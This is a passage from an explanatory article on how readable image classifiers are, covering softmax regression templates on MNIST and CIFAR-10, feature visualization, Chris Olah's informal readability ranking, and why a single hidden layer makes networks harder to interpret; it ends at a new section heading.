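# How readable image classifiers are, from softmax regression on MNIST to AlexNet

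## The data sets, the networks and what counts as readable

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a category, such as "7" or "goose". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network classifies most of a large collection of labelled pictures correctly. Nobody writes down a rule for recognizing a goose, so if one exists, it is in the weights. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to extract such rules.

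How well this works varies greatly between networks, and size is a poor guide. Some classifiers have weights that form recognizable pictures when drawn, while others of similar accuracy have weights that look like random specks. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and then helped to start the AI company Anthropic, once ranked the familiar kinds of image classifier by readability, based on his experience. He put a tiny network with a single hidden layer well below networks with many layers and a thousand categories. To follow his ranking, a reader needs to know three data sets, some vocabulary and what it means to understand a network, which is the hardest of these to define.

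### The data sets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that they took the training images in equal parts from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box, and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 × 28 field. The centring matters for readability because it gives each pixel roughly the same meaning in every image (the middle of a 0 is nearly always blank), so a picture made of one weight per pixel has some chance of resembling a digit.

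CIFAR-10 consists of very small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images of each. A horse, for example, may face either way, stand near or far, and have grass or sky behind it, so no pixel has a fixed meaning.

ImageNet is much larger. The commonly used version comes from a 2012 recognition contest, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives its size as 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog.

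| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 | varies; networks usually take a crop of about 224 × 224 |
| Colour | grey levels | red, green, blue | red, green, blue |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | about 150,000 per crop |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Images | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | about 1.3 million training |

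### Units, weights and scores

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A unit that takes its input directly from an MNIST image has 784 weights, one per pixel. Drawing these weights on the 28 × 28 grid gives a picture called the unit's template. Ink raises the sum where the template is bright and lowers it where the template is dark.

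Hidden layers are the layers of units between the pixels and the output. After computing its weighted sum, a hidden unit usually applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the ReLU, a second layer would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A reader could multiply the two sets of weights together and draw the result as a single template per class. The ReLU lets the layers compute things that no single layer can, but a reader can no longer reduce them to one template per class this way, because the units at zero change from image to image.

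The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. Softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

For instance, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. Softmax regression is a classifier with no hidden layer that computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class and then applies softmax.

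A convolutional layer applies a much smaller set of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1), the nine products of weight and pixel sum to 3. On an evenly bright patch they sum to −3 + 3 = 0. On a patch with only its left column bright they sum to −3, which a ReLU turns into 0. The filter and ReLU together therefore detect only vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right. Sliding the filter across an MNIST image gives 26 × 26 = 676 outputs from the same nine weights.

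The grid of results is called a channel, and researchers usually treat each channel as one unit. For a colour image, the filter needs nine weights for each of red, green and blue, and a person can still draw it as a tiny colour picture. In later layers, a filter spans every channel of the layer before, often dozens or hundreds, so there is no longer an obvious way to draw it.

### Three things "readable" can mean

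By the weakest standard, a network is readable if its weights look like something a person recognizes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that first-layer weights often look like pen strokes when the training data are digits, and like edges when the data are patches of natural images. A stricter standard is that a person can name a unit by what activates it, such as wheels or fur. The strictest standard requires a written description of the computation itself that yields predictions, which an experimenter then checks by intervening in the network. The usual intervention is ablation, which means disabling a unit or replacing its activity and seeing how the output changes.

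Olah set an even stricter standard for readability in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview. He described understanding parts of a network well enough to read algorithms off the weights, and then to write the weights by hand. This standard is rarely met. He said the largest piece of a network that he and his colleagues had carefully understood by then had about 50,000 parameters.

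A reader can recognize the pattern in each unit's weights and still not know what the network computes, as a toy example shows. Suppose a network has two hidden units with perfectly clean templates, a vertical stroke for unit A and a horizontal stroke for unit B. Each unit is 1 when its stroke is present and 0 otherwise. Here are three ways the next layer might use them to score a class.

| Score computed from A and B | Both strokes present | Both strokes present, B disabled |
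|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(A − B) | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, each stroke counts as separate evidence. The middle row requires both strokes, and in the bottom row the horizontal stroke suppresses the response to the vertical one. All three networks have identical templates, so someone who looked only at the pictures would call them equally readable without knowing which computation each one uses. Disabling B immediately distinguishes the three networks.

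Real networks have hundreds of such units, and the difficulty is the same. Erhan and colleagues tried three techniques for depicting what the same second-layer units do in a network trained on MNIST. Adding up the first-layer templates, each weighted by its connection to the unit, mostly recovered fragments. Sampling images from the network with the unit switched on gave averages that looked like whole digits. Optimizing an image for the unit gave sharper patterns than either. The team had no objective measure for choosing among the three. The first-layer templates could be viewed directly, but viewing them did not settle how the second layer used them.

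Ugly weights are not conclusive evidence of a bad model either. Erhan and colleagues write that they might have dismissed one of their networks, trained on natural image patches, as a bad model because its first-layer weights looked so unpromising. Its second layer, however, contained clear edge and grating patterns.

### Two ways to name a unit

The simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a whole data set through the network, keep the images that activate the unit most strongly, and look for what they share. This takes little computation, and the images are real. But Erhan and colleagues pointed out that the method does not specify how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that only part of each image may be responsible for the activation. If the images with the strongest activations all show a dog on a lawn, the unit may respond to the dog, its fur or the lawn.

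The alternative is feature visualization, also known as activation maximization: making an image that activates the unit strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where experimenters look for the preferred stimulus of a brain cell. For an artificial unit with activation a(x) on image x, the experimenter freezes the weights, starts from random pixels, and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

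x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. This is the same machinery that trains networks, pointed at the image instead of the weights. The recipe has lasted: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states it in nearly this form.

Feature visualization has to constrain the image in some way. The activation of a first-layer unit before any ReLU is w·x + b, where x is the image as a list of numbers, w the weights and b the bias, and making the image more intense raises it without limit. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the length of x at some value ρ. Then w·x equals ‖w‖ρ times the cosine of the angle between image and weights, and it is largest when the two point the same way, at x = ρw/‖w‖. That image is the unit's template, up to overall intensity. For units that read pixels directly, feature visualization therefore shows nothing that drawing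 the weights would not, and it only becomes useful one layer up. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the corresponding observation about a single convolution, whose optimized inputs are nearly the same as the filters.

In 2009 Erhan and colleagues tried it on networks trained on 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST digits. They ran the optimization from nine random starting images for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns looked like pseudo-digits. When they fed each unit's pattern back into the network, it activated that unit and few others. The MNIST networks they show had learned to model the images without labels and were not yet classifiers, although they report similar observations after training with labels. Different starting images also led to similar patterns for 12 × 12 patches of natural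 images, but not for 20 × 20 patches, so they doubted that the method would work on larger pictures.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit also works on large convolutional networks, but it needs added constraints. Without them, it mostly produces noise, fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) showed that combining several constraints gives much more recognizable pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article with many worked examples from the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, sorts these constraints into penalties on fine detail, random shifts and rotations of the image between steps, and learned models of what natural images look like. The literature calls these constraints regularization too, though they act on the image and play no part in training the network. The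 stronger the constraint, the harder it is to tell whether a recognizable picture of a goose came from the network or from the constraint.

To visualize a class, researchers normally maximize its logit (the unnormalized score) rather than its softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' scores. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) gives this reason for using logits. *Feature Visualization* also reports that logits give better pictures, but says that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

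*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) describes an MNIST classifier small enough for an exact solver to find the input that provably activates each hidden unit most strongly. The network had three hidden layers of eight ReLU units each and 93.04% test accuracy. No visual pattern was recognizable in the examples shown, and a weak optimizer cannot be the reason, because the solver found the true optimum. A network this narrow is unusual, and the solver had no constraint pulling it towards natural-looking digits, but the result shows that a unit's strongest input need not contain a recognizable pattern.

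Even a clear picture can mislead about what a unit does. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit whose optimized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Optimizing for several different images at once produced versions without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The data set images, which included a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture, supported this. Another unit responded to many kinds of ball, which are all variations on one idea. A third responded to cats, foxes and cars. Units like this third one, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

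A polysemantic unit is easy to confuse with a misnamed one. Olah gives the example of a supposed golden retriever detector that turns out to respond to floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds. That unit responds to one feature, so a better name fixes the mistake. A polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, has no single feature to name. A network full of such units can fail the naming standard even if every individual visualization is crisp.

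### Olah's ordering

Olah set out his ranking in a comment on the LessWrong forum, in reply to the post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. The post dates from 5 December 2022 and a comment of 3 May 2023 appears to link to his reply, so he probably wrote it in the months between. It runs as follows:

1. An MNIST model without a hidden layer, that is, softmax regression, is easy to understand.
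2. An MNIST model with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand.
3. Large convolutional models of MNIST or CIFAR are perhaps slightly easier, since their filters sometimes look nice.
4. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few units that a person can make sense of.
5. InceptionV1, Google's ImageNet network of 2014 and the same network as GoogLeNet, seems more interpretable still.

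Olah added that these were all "qualitative observations / not rigorous / not systematic", and he offered several possible causes without settling on one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article with Olah as lead author, gives some earlier support for the last step. It used GoogLeNet because the network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and said that the reason was still under investigation. But both observations come from Olah and concern the same network, so the article adds little independent support.

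The standard for readability also changes along the ranking. Softmax regression is easy to read in the most demanding sense, because its templates and biases are the entire computation. The convolutional models are credited for filters that look nice, and AlexNet for units that a person can name. A network could move from second to fourth place on this list without anyone being able to write down more of what it computes. Some steps in the ranking also change the data as well as the network. Adding a hidden layer to an MNIST model leaves the data the same, as does going from AlexNet to InceptionV1, but going from a CIFAR model to AlexNet increases the image size, the number of classes and the number of training examples. Testing the ordering therefore requires taking the networks one at a time, starting with softmax regression, and establishing which standard each one meets and who has measured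 it.

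## Softmax regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Softmax regression is the easiest model in Olah's ranking, and on MNIST it is also tiny. Each of the ten digits has 784 weights and one bias, which makes 7,850 numbers in all. If x_i is the value of pixel i, the logit of digit k is

z_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ki x_i,

and softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to the correct digit c. The trained model classifies about 92% of the test images correctly, so it gets roughly one image in thirteen wrong.

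Anyone with the 7,850 numbers and a calculator can reproduce every decision. It is less clear what a person learns by looking at the templates, and several natural interpretations of them are wrong.

### Reading a digit's template

The online machine learning guide ml4a shows the templates of such a model with high weights in white and low weights in black. The template for 0 looks like a blurry ring with a dark centre. Ink along the ring raises the score for 0, while ink in the centre lowers it, because zeros have a hole where most other digits have ink. All ten learned templates look a little like blurred averages of their digits.

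A miniature version shows the arithmetic. Suppose that images have only 3 × 3 pixels, that ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, and that there are two classes with no biases. A "0" is the ring of eight outer pixels, and a "1" is the middle column. Let the template for 0 have a weight of +1 on every outer pixel and −2 in the centre. Let the template for 1 have +1 down the middle column and −1 everywhere else. Blank pixels contribute nothing, so only three pixels matter when the image is a 1:

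| Inked pixel | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Weight for 0, altered model | Weight for 1, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Centre | −2 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Bottom middle | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Logit** | **0** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

In the original model the logits are 0 and 3, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 95%. The difference between the logits comes entirely from the centre pixel. Ink at the top and bottom of the column has a positive weight in both templates, so it favours neither class. A reader who looked only at the template for 1 would miss this.

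### Only differences between templates matter

The last two columns of the table come from a model in which both centre weights are 3 higher. Its template for 0 has +1 at all nine pixels, so it looks like a plain bright square with no hole. But the logits still differ by 3, so the probabilities are the same, as they are for every other image.

For any number of classes, adding the same list of numbers v to every class's weights and the same constant c to every bias leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every logit rises by v·x + c, and the common factor exp(v·x + c) cancels in the softmax formula. On MNIST, v and c together are 785 numbers that anyone can choose freely. For example, adding a picture of a cat to all ten templates would make every template show a cat without changing the accuracy.

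A template therefore has no meaning by itself. One remedy is to subtract the average of the ten templates from each, so that the weights at every pixel sum to zero across the classes. A bright pixel in the template for 7 then means that ink there favours 7 more than it favours the average class. To see why the model chose 7 over 1 for some image, a reader needs the difference w_7 − w_1, and there are 45 such differences, one for each pair of classes.

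In practice the problem is milder than the cat suggests, because of how training works. For a single image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class k is

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) x,

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the p_k and the y_k sum to 1, so these ten gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the ten templates. If the weights start out small and random, their sum stays small and random, and the raw templates are already close to the centred ones.

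The same difficulty arises, for a different reason, in other models whose inputs fall into categories. In *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021) rewrote a network's logits as a constant, plus a term for each value that each pixel can take, plus terms for pairs of pixels, and so on. Infinitely many choices of coefficients give the same function. Each pixel has exactly one value, so adding a number G to the constant and subtracting G/N from all the single-pixel coefficients, where N is the number of pixels, changes nothing. Zamuner and De Los Rios call this choice a gauge, a term from physics. They fix it before interpreting anything, by making the coefficients average to zero over a pixel's possible values.

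They then applied this to a shallow network trained on MNIST images with two bits per pixel. The single-pixel terms gave maps that somewhat resembled the digits, but on their own they classified only 72.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.4% for the whole network. With the terms for pairs of pixels added, they classified 90.8% correctly. So digit-like maps from a network can leave out much of what it uses to classify images. Softmax regression has no pair terms, so its templates and biases describe the whole model.

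### Blank pixels and correlated pixels

The gradient formula also explains why the edges of MNIST templates are often speckled. The update to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so if a pixel is blank in every training image, its weights keep their random initial values, which appear as speckle. The box that holds each MNIST digit leaves a margin of about four pixels on each side, so training leaves a good part of each template more or less unchanged. A penalty on large weights (weight decay) would shrink the speckle because it acts on every weight, including those whose pixels are always blank.

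Correlated pixels can also make the weights in the middle of the image misleading. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every image. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 give the same score, because only their sum matters. A reader who saw 5 and −3 might conclude that ink on the second pixel counts against the class, when the two pixels together count for it. Real neighbours are not perfectly correlated, so the data do determine their weights, but only through the minority of images in which one has ink and the other does not. A penalty on the sum of squared weights would favour 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2 rather than 4 or 34, which is why such penalties tend to produce smoother templates.

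### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have met this problem too. They often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from recordings at many points in the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that using the points with large weights to locate the relevant activity can give badly wrong results. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut, where such a mistake could be serious.

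Their simplest example has two measurements. One contains the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best linear classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). The second measurement carries no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first because subtracting it cancels the disturbance. In an image, x₂ might be the brightness of a background patch, which varies with the brightness of the whole photograph, and the classifier would subtract it to correct for the lighting.

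Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they specify how to extract the signal from the data. A pattern, by contrast, specifies how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. For a linear model with a single output ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σ_x w / var(ŝ),

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the measurements. If s and d are independent, with variances σ_s² and σ_d², then the first row of Σ_x is (σ_s² + σ_d², σ_d²) and the second is (σ_d², σ_d²). Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (σ_s², 0), and dividing by var(ŝ) = σ_s² gives (1, 0). The pattern correctly puts the signal in the first measurement only.

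A classifier can even give the larger weight to a measurement that is uninformative on its own. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in the average of x₁ but not in the average of x₂, and the two measurements are correlated. The optimal classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Adding x₂ raises the output's correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

They also ran a simulation that resembles image classification. It had 64 measurements on an 8 × 8 grid, with the signal in two corners and a stronger disturbance that overlapped it in one of them. Over 100 simulated data sets, the weights of the unregularized classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, and the patterns they computed from the same weights reached 0.96 or more. All the classifiers, including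 the regularized ones, put large weights on a corner that contained the disturbance but no signal. Haufe and colleagues argue that regularization does not make weights more interpretable. That seems slightly too strong given these correlations, although the computed patterns were still much closer to the true pattern than the regularized weights were.

For MNIST, the pattern is easy to approximate well. Haufe and colleagues note that one can replace the classifier's output with the true label and take the covariance of each pixel with that label. For the label "is a 7", this covariance is proportional to the average 7 minus the average of all digits, so computing it requires no classifier. The pattern therefore describes the handwriting, while the template describes what the model does with it. The two are proportional only if the pixels are uncorrelated, which is far from true of pen strokes.

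The filter shows how the model decides, including weights that only cancel something out, while the pattern shows where 7s have ink. People often look at the filter to find where the ink is, a mistake that is easy to make when the templates resemble digits.

### Cleaner templates at the same accuracy

If many sets of weights give nearly the same predictions on the data, perhaps a different training method would arrive at a more readable set. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, tried this by replacing the weighted sum with a distance. Their model treats each template w_k as a point in the same space as the images and measures how far the image is from it:

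d_k = ‖w_k − x‖.

It then assigns the probabilities

p_k = (1/d_kⁿ) / Σ_j (1/d_jⁿ),

where n is a fixed exponent. The nearest template gets the highest probability, and the loss is still −log p_c. Under cross-entropy, a probability of 1 requires an infinitely large logit, so training can keep enlarging the weights for as long as it runs. Here the probability reaches 1 when the template coincides with the image, and training has a finite target. With many different images per class, the natural compromise is somewhere near their centre.

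On MNIST, Baek and colleagues trained two models with 784 × 10 weights, each for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The cross-entropy model reached 92.50% test accuracy and the harmonic model 92.49%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The harmonic templates looked like average digits, and most of their weights near the border were almost exactly zero, unlike those of the cross-entropy templates. Baek and colleagues explain that cross-entropy gives training no incentive to remove irrelevant background weights. The harmonic model uses the distance between an image and each template, so a non-zero weight w on a pixel that is always blank adds w² to the squared distance from every image, including those of the template's own class. Adding the same image, such as a cat, to all ten templates also changes the harmonic model's probabilities, though it leaves the cross-entropy model's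 unchanged.

The two models are more alike than their formulas suggest. Expanding the square gives

‖w_k − x‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(w_k·x − ½‖w_k‖²).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for all classes, so the nearest template is the one with the largest value of w_k·x − ½‖w_k‖². This is an ordinary linear score with a bias of −½‖w_k‖². A softmax regression with the harmonic templates and these biases would choose the same digit for every image, although its probabilities would differ. So there is a softmax regression with clean, digit-like templates that does as well as the usual speckled one, and standard training simply does not find it. (Baek and colleagues also present five points in a plane, one of them surrounded by the other four, that their harmonic model can separate and their cross-entropy model cannot. The likely reason is that they define the cross-entropy model without biases. With a bias for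 each class, softmax regression can separate those points too.)

The two models are equally accurate, and one is more readable, but only in the weakest sense: its weights look more like something a person recognizes. Baek and colleagues judge this from the plotted weights and do not measure it. Both models were already transparent in the sense that a person can compute their decisions by hand. A template that resembles an average 3 also does not show what separates a 3 from an 8. To see that, the reader still has to subtract one template from the other.

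### What the weights predict about a 3 and a 7

A better test of understanding is whether someone can predict something new about the model's behaviour from its weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made such a prediction in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a model even simpler than softmax regression. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s. It has one template w and one bias b, and it computes the probability of one of the two digits as σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It misclassified 1.6% of the images.

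They then asked which small change to an image would do the most damage, if no pixel may change by more than ε. For this model the weights give the exact answer. Changing pixel i by an amount η_i changes the score by w_i η_i, so the worst choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

ε Σ_i |w_i|.

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can easily read images changed by this much.

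Such a small change has a large effect because the contributions from all the pixels add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights have an average size of 0.05. The score then shifts by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8, which multiplies the odds of one digit against the other by about 18,000. Random noise of the same size per pixel is nearly harmless by comparison because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal size, the typical shift is √784 = 28 times smaller, or about 0.35.

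For the full ten-digit problem, the direction of the worst small change depends on the image, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k. The factors p_k − y_k sum to zero, so again only differences between templates matter. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of this gradient, a softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%. The same method gave an error rate of 89.4% for a maxout network, which has hidden layers and is less readable.

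Researchers disagree about whether a person could have predicted this from the picture of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the damaging change was "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having to do with 3s and 7s. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the changes that fool linear MNIST models as visible, dominated by broad shapes instead of fine detail, and roughly similar to the weights of a classifier that compares an image with the average of each class. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, the corresponding changes are fine-grained and have no meaningful interpretation.

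Part of the disagreement comes from taking the signs of the weights. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returns to the 3-versus-7 model and points out that the image of the signs has a noisy border, roughly three to five pixels wide, where the weights themselves are close to zero. Taking the sign turns a weight of 0.0001 into 1, so the noise in the border looks as important as the strokes. Changing the input image in proportion to the weights instead produced nearly the same error rate with less distortion. However, the paper initialized the weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, so a recognizable result is less surprising than it would be from a random start.

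The border weights had no effect on ordinary MNIST images because those pixels were blank, but they contribute once someone adds grey to the border. Two models can therefore agree on every image in the data set and disagree on altered ones, and a reader who had dismissed the border as irrelevant would be right only about the test set. Training on the altered images would penalize the border weights. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, such training amounts to reducing the model's margin of confidence by ε Σ_i |w_i|, so any weight that does not help separate the digits only lowers that confidence.

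### One template per class on photographs

On CIFAR-10, softmax regression has 3,072 weights per class, one for each pixel in each of red, green and blue. The algebra above still holds, and the templates are now small colour pictures, but they are harder to read, even one pixel at a time. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives an example with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1. The products are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, which gives a logit of −96.8. The last weight is by far the largest but contributes almost nothing, because its pixel is nearly black. On MNIST, where pixels are close to either ink or blank, the template shows fairly directly what each inked pixel contributes, but with a photograph the reader needs to see the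 image as well.

*CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a copy of notes for the same course, describes the trained templates. One would expect the "ship" template to have positive weights on blue, particularly at the sides, where water is likely. The "horse" template seems to show a horse with a head at each end, because some horses in the data face left and others face right. The "car" template is red and blends cars seen from all sides. ml4a reports blue edges for both airplanes and ships, and templates that are far less defined than those from MNIST.

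The notes take the red car template as a hint that red is the most common car colour in CIFAR-10. That may be true, but the template cannot establish it, because it is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense. It could be red because red is rare among frogs, ships and deer, which would make red good evidence for a car even if most cars are white or grey. Averaging the car photographs would settle the question.

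Training choices also change how the templates look. Course slides from the University of British Columbia show linear CIFAR-10 templates trained with different penalties on the size of the weights, using squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. The slides label one row of templates as overfitted and suggest that another may be too smooth. How readable linear classifiers seem might therefore depend on which row a person sees.

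Accuracy is poor. ml4a gives 37%, where guessing would yield 10%, although it quotes the same figure for a network with two layers, so it is best treated as approximate. More careful training would not remove the main obstacle, which follows from the model being linear. Let L be a photograph of a horse facing left and R one of a horse facing right, and blend them into the image (L + R)/2. For any linear score f,

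f((L + R)/2) = ½ f(L) + ½ f(R).

The same is true of the difference between two logits. If "horse" beats "deer" on both photographs, it must also beat "deer" on the two-headed blend, by the average of the two margins. The two-headed template reflects this limitation, since the model cannot accept both horses and reject the blend.

A linear model cannot separate some arrangements of classes. Li and colleagues give the example of two classes in a plane, where one fills the upper right and lower left quarters and the other fills the remaining two. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. The origin is the midpoint of both pairs. A linear score that is positive on the first pair must be positive at the origin, and one that is negative on the second pair must be negative there, so no linear score can do both. Photographs easily produce this kind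 of arrangement. A bright car on a dark road and a dark car on a bright road are both cars, and recognizing them depends on the relation between pixels, which a sum of separate pixel contributions cannot express.

MNIST avoids most of this because the variants of a centred digit overlap enough for one template to fit them all reasonably well. For photographs, *CS231n_Notes_1.2* suggests adding a hidden layer. One hidden unit might detect a green car facing left and another a blue car facing the front, and the next layer would add their outputs into a score for "car". Each hidden unit would have its own template, which could in principle be as easy to recognize as a digit's.

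## A single hidden layer on MNIST

With one layer of hidden units between the pixels and the logits, accuracy on MNIST rises from about 92% to 95% or more, even if the layer is small and the training short. In Olah's ranking the same change takes the model from easy to very hard to understand. The network still has only two formulas. If x_i is the value of pixel i, hidden unit j computes

h_j = ReLU(a_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i),

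and the logit of digit k is

z_k = b_k + Σ_j v_kj h_j.

The incoming weights w_j form the unit's template, as before, and the ten outgoing weights v_kj determine how the unit affects each digit. With 40 hidden units, the network has 31,810 parameters, about four times as many as softmax regression. The added parameters make it harder to read, but the ReLU causes a worse problem.

### Every image has its own templates

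For a given image, some hidden units are on, and the others are at zero and contribute nothing. If S is the set of units that are on, then

z_k = b_k + Σ_{j∈S} v_kj a_j + (Σ_{j∈S} v_kj w_j)·x.

This is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels, as in softmax regression, so for one image the network is as transparent as the model without a hidden layer. The sum in brackets is the effective template of digit k for this image. We can draw it, list each pixel's contribution to the logit, and subtract the effective template for 1 from the one for 7 to see why the network gave 7 a higher logit than 1.

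The next image may turn on a different set of units and so have different effective templates. Forty units allow 2⁴⁰ sets, or about 1.1 trillion. The 60,000 training images can use at most 60,000 of these, but that could still mean 600,000 effective templates, ten for each image. Even for a single image, the templates hold only until a change to the pixels turns a unit on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues could calculate the worst small change to a 3 or a 7 exactly because their linear model had the same template for every image. With a hidden layer, the same calculation is exact only for changes too small to turn any unit on or off.

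Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, explained individual decisions without assuming that the change is small. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 tanh units and classified 96.90% of the test images correctly. The tanh function squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, so the units saturate gradually instead of switching. For a correctly classified image, they held all pixels but one fixed and searched that pixel's whole range for values that kept the digit's probability at least as high as before. The pixel's relevance is one minus the share of its range that qualifies. If a quarter qualifies, the relevance is 0.75, and if the whole range does, it is zero.

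The relevant pixels mostly lay on the digit or along its edges, but several were some distance away, and Adam and Likas did not explain why. They also applied the method to measurements of iris flowers, where networks with two and eight hidden units produced completely different relevance maps for the same task. Each relevance map explains a single decision without involving the hidden units, so the maps don't show what those units do.

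### Templates that cancel

One might hope to summarize the network by adding up the hidden templates, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows how badly this can fail. Let unit A have incoming weights (1, −1) and unit B have (−1, 1), with no biases, and let both have an outgoing weight of 1. The output is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

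| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Effective template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network measures the contrast between two pixels, regardless of which is brighter. But the sum of the two templates is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), so a reader who relied on that sum would conclude that the network's output doesn't depend on its input. Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, lists such "cancellations of terms" among the reasons networks with hidden layers are less than transparent.

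A linear score could not do this, for the same reason that it could not accept both a bright car on a dark road and a dark car on a bright one. The hidden layer solves this by using opposite templates for different images, which are the same templates that cancel in the sum.

Other hidden units can compute the same function, so knowing the function does not tell a reader what the units respond to. When each pixel is either 0 or 1, |x₁ − x₂| is the logical function XOR, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, analyse an XOR network in which one hidden unit is on if at least one input is 1 and the other only if both are. The output is on when the first unit is on and the second is off. This network gives the same output as the one in the table for all four black-and-white inputs, but its hidden units respond to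 how many pixels are 1, whereas A and B compare the two pixels.

### Strokes in the textbook and patches in the plots

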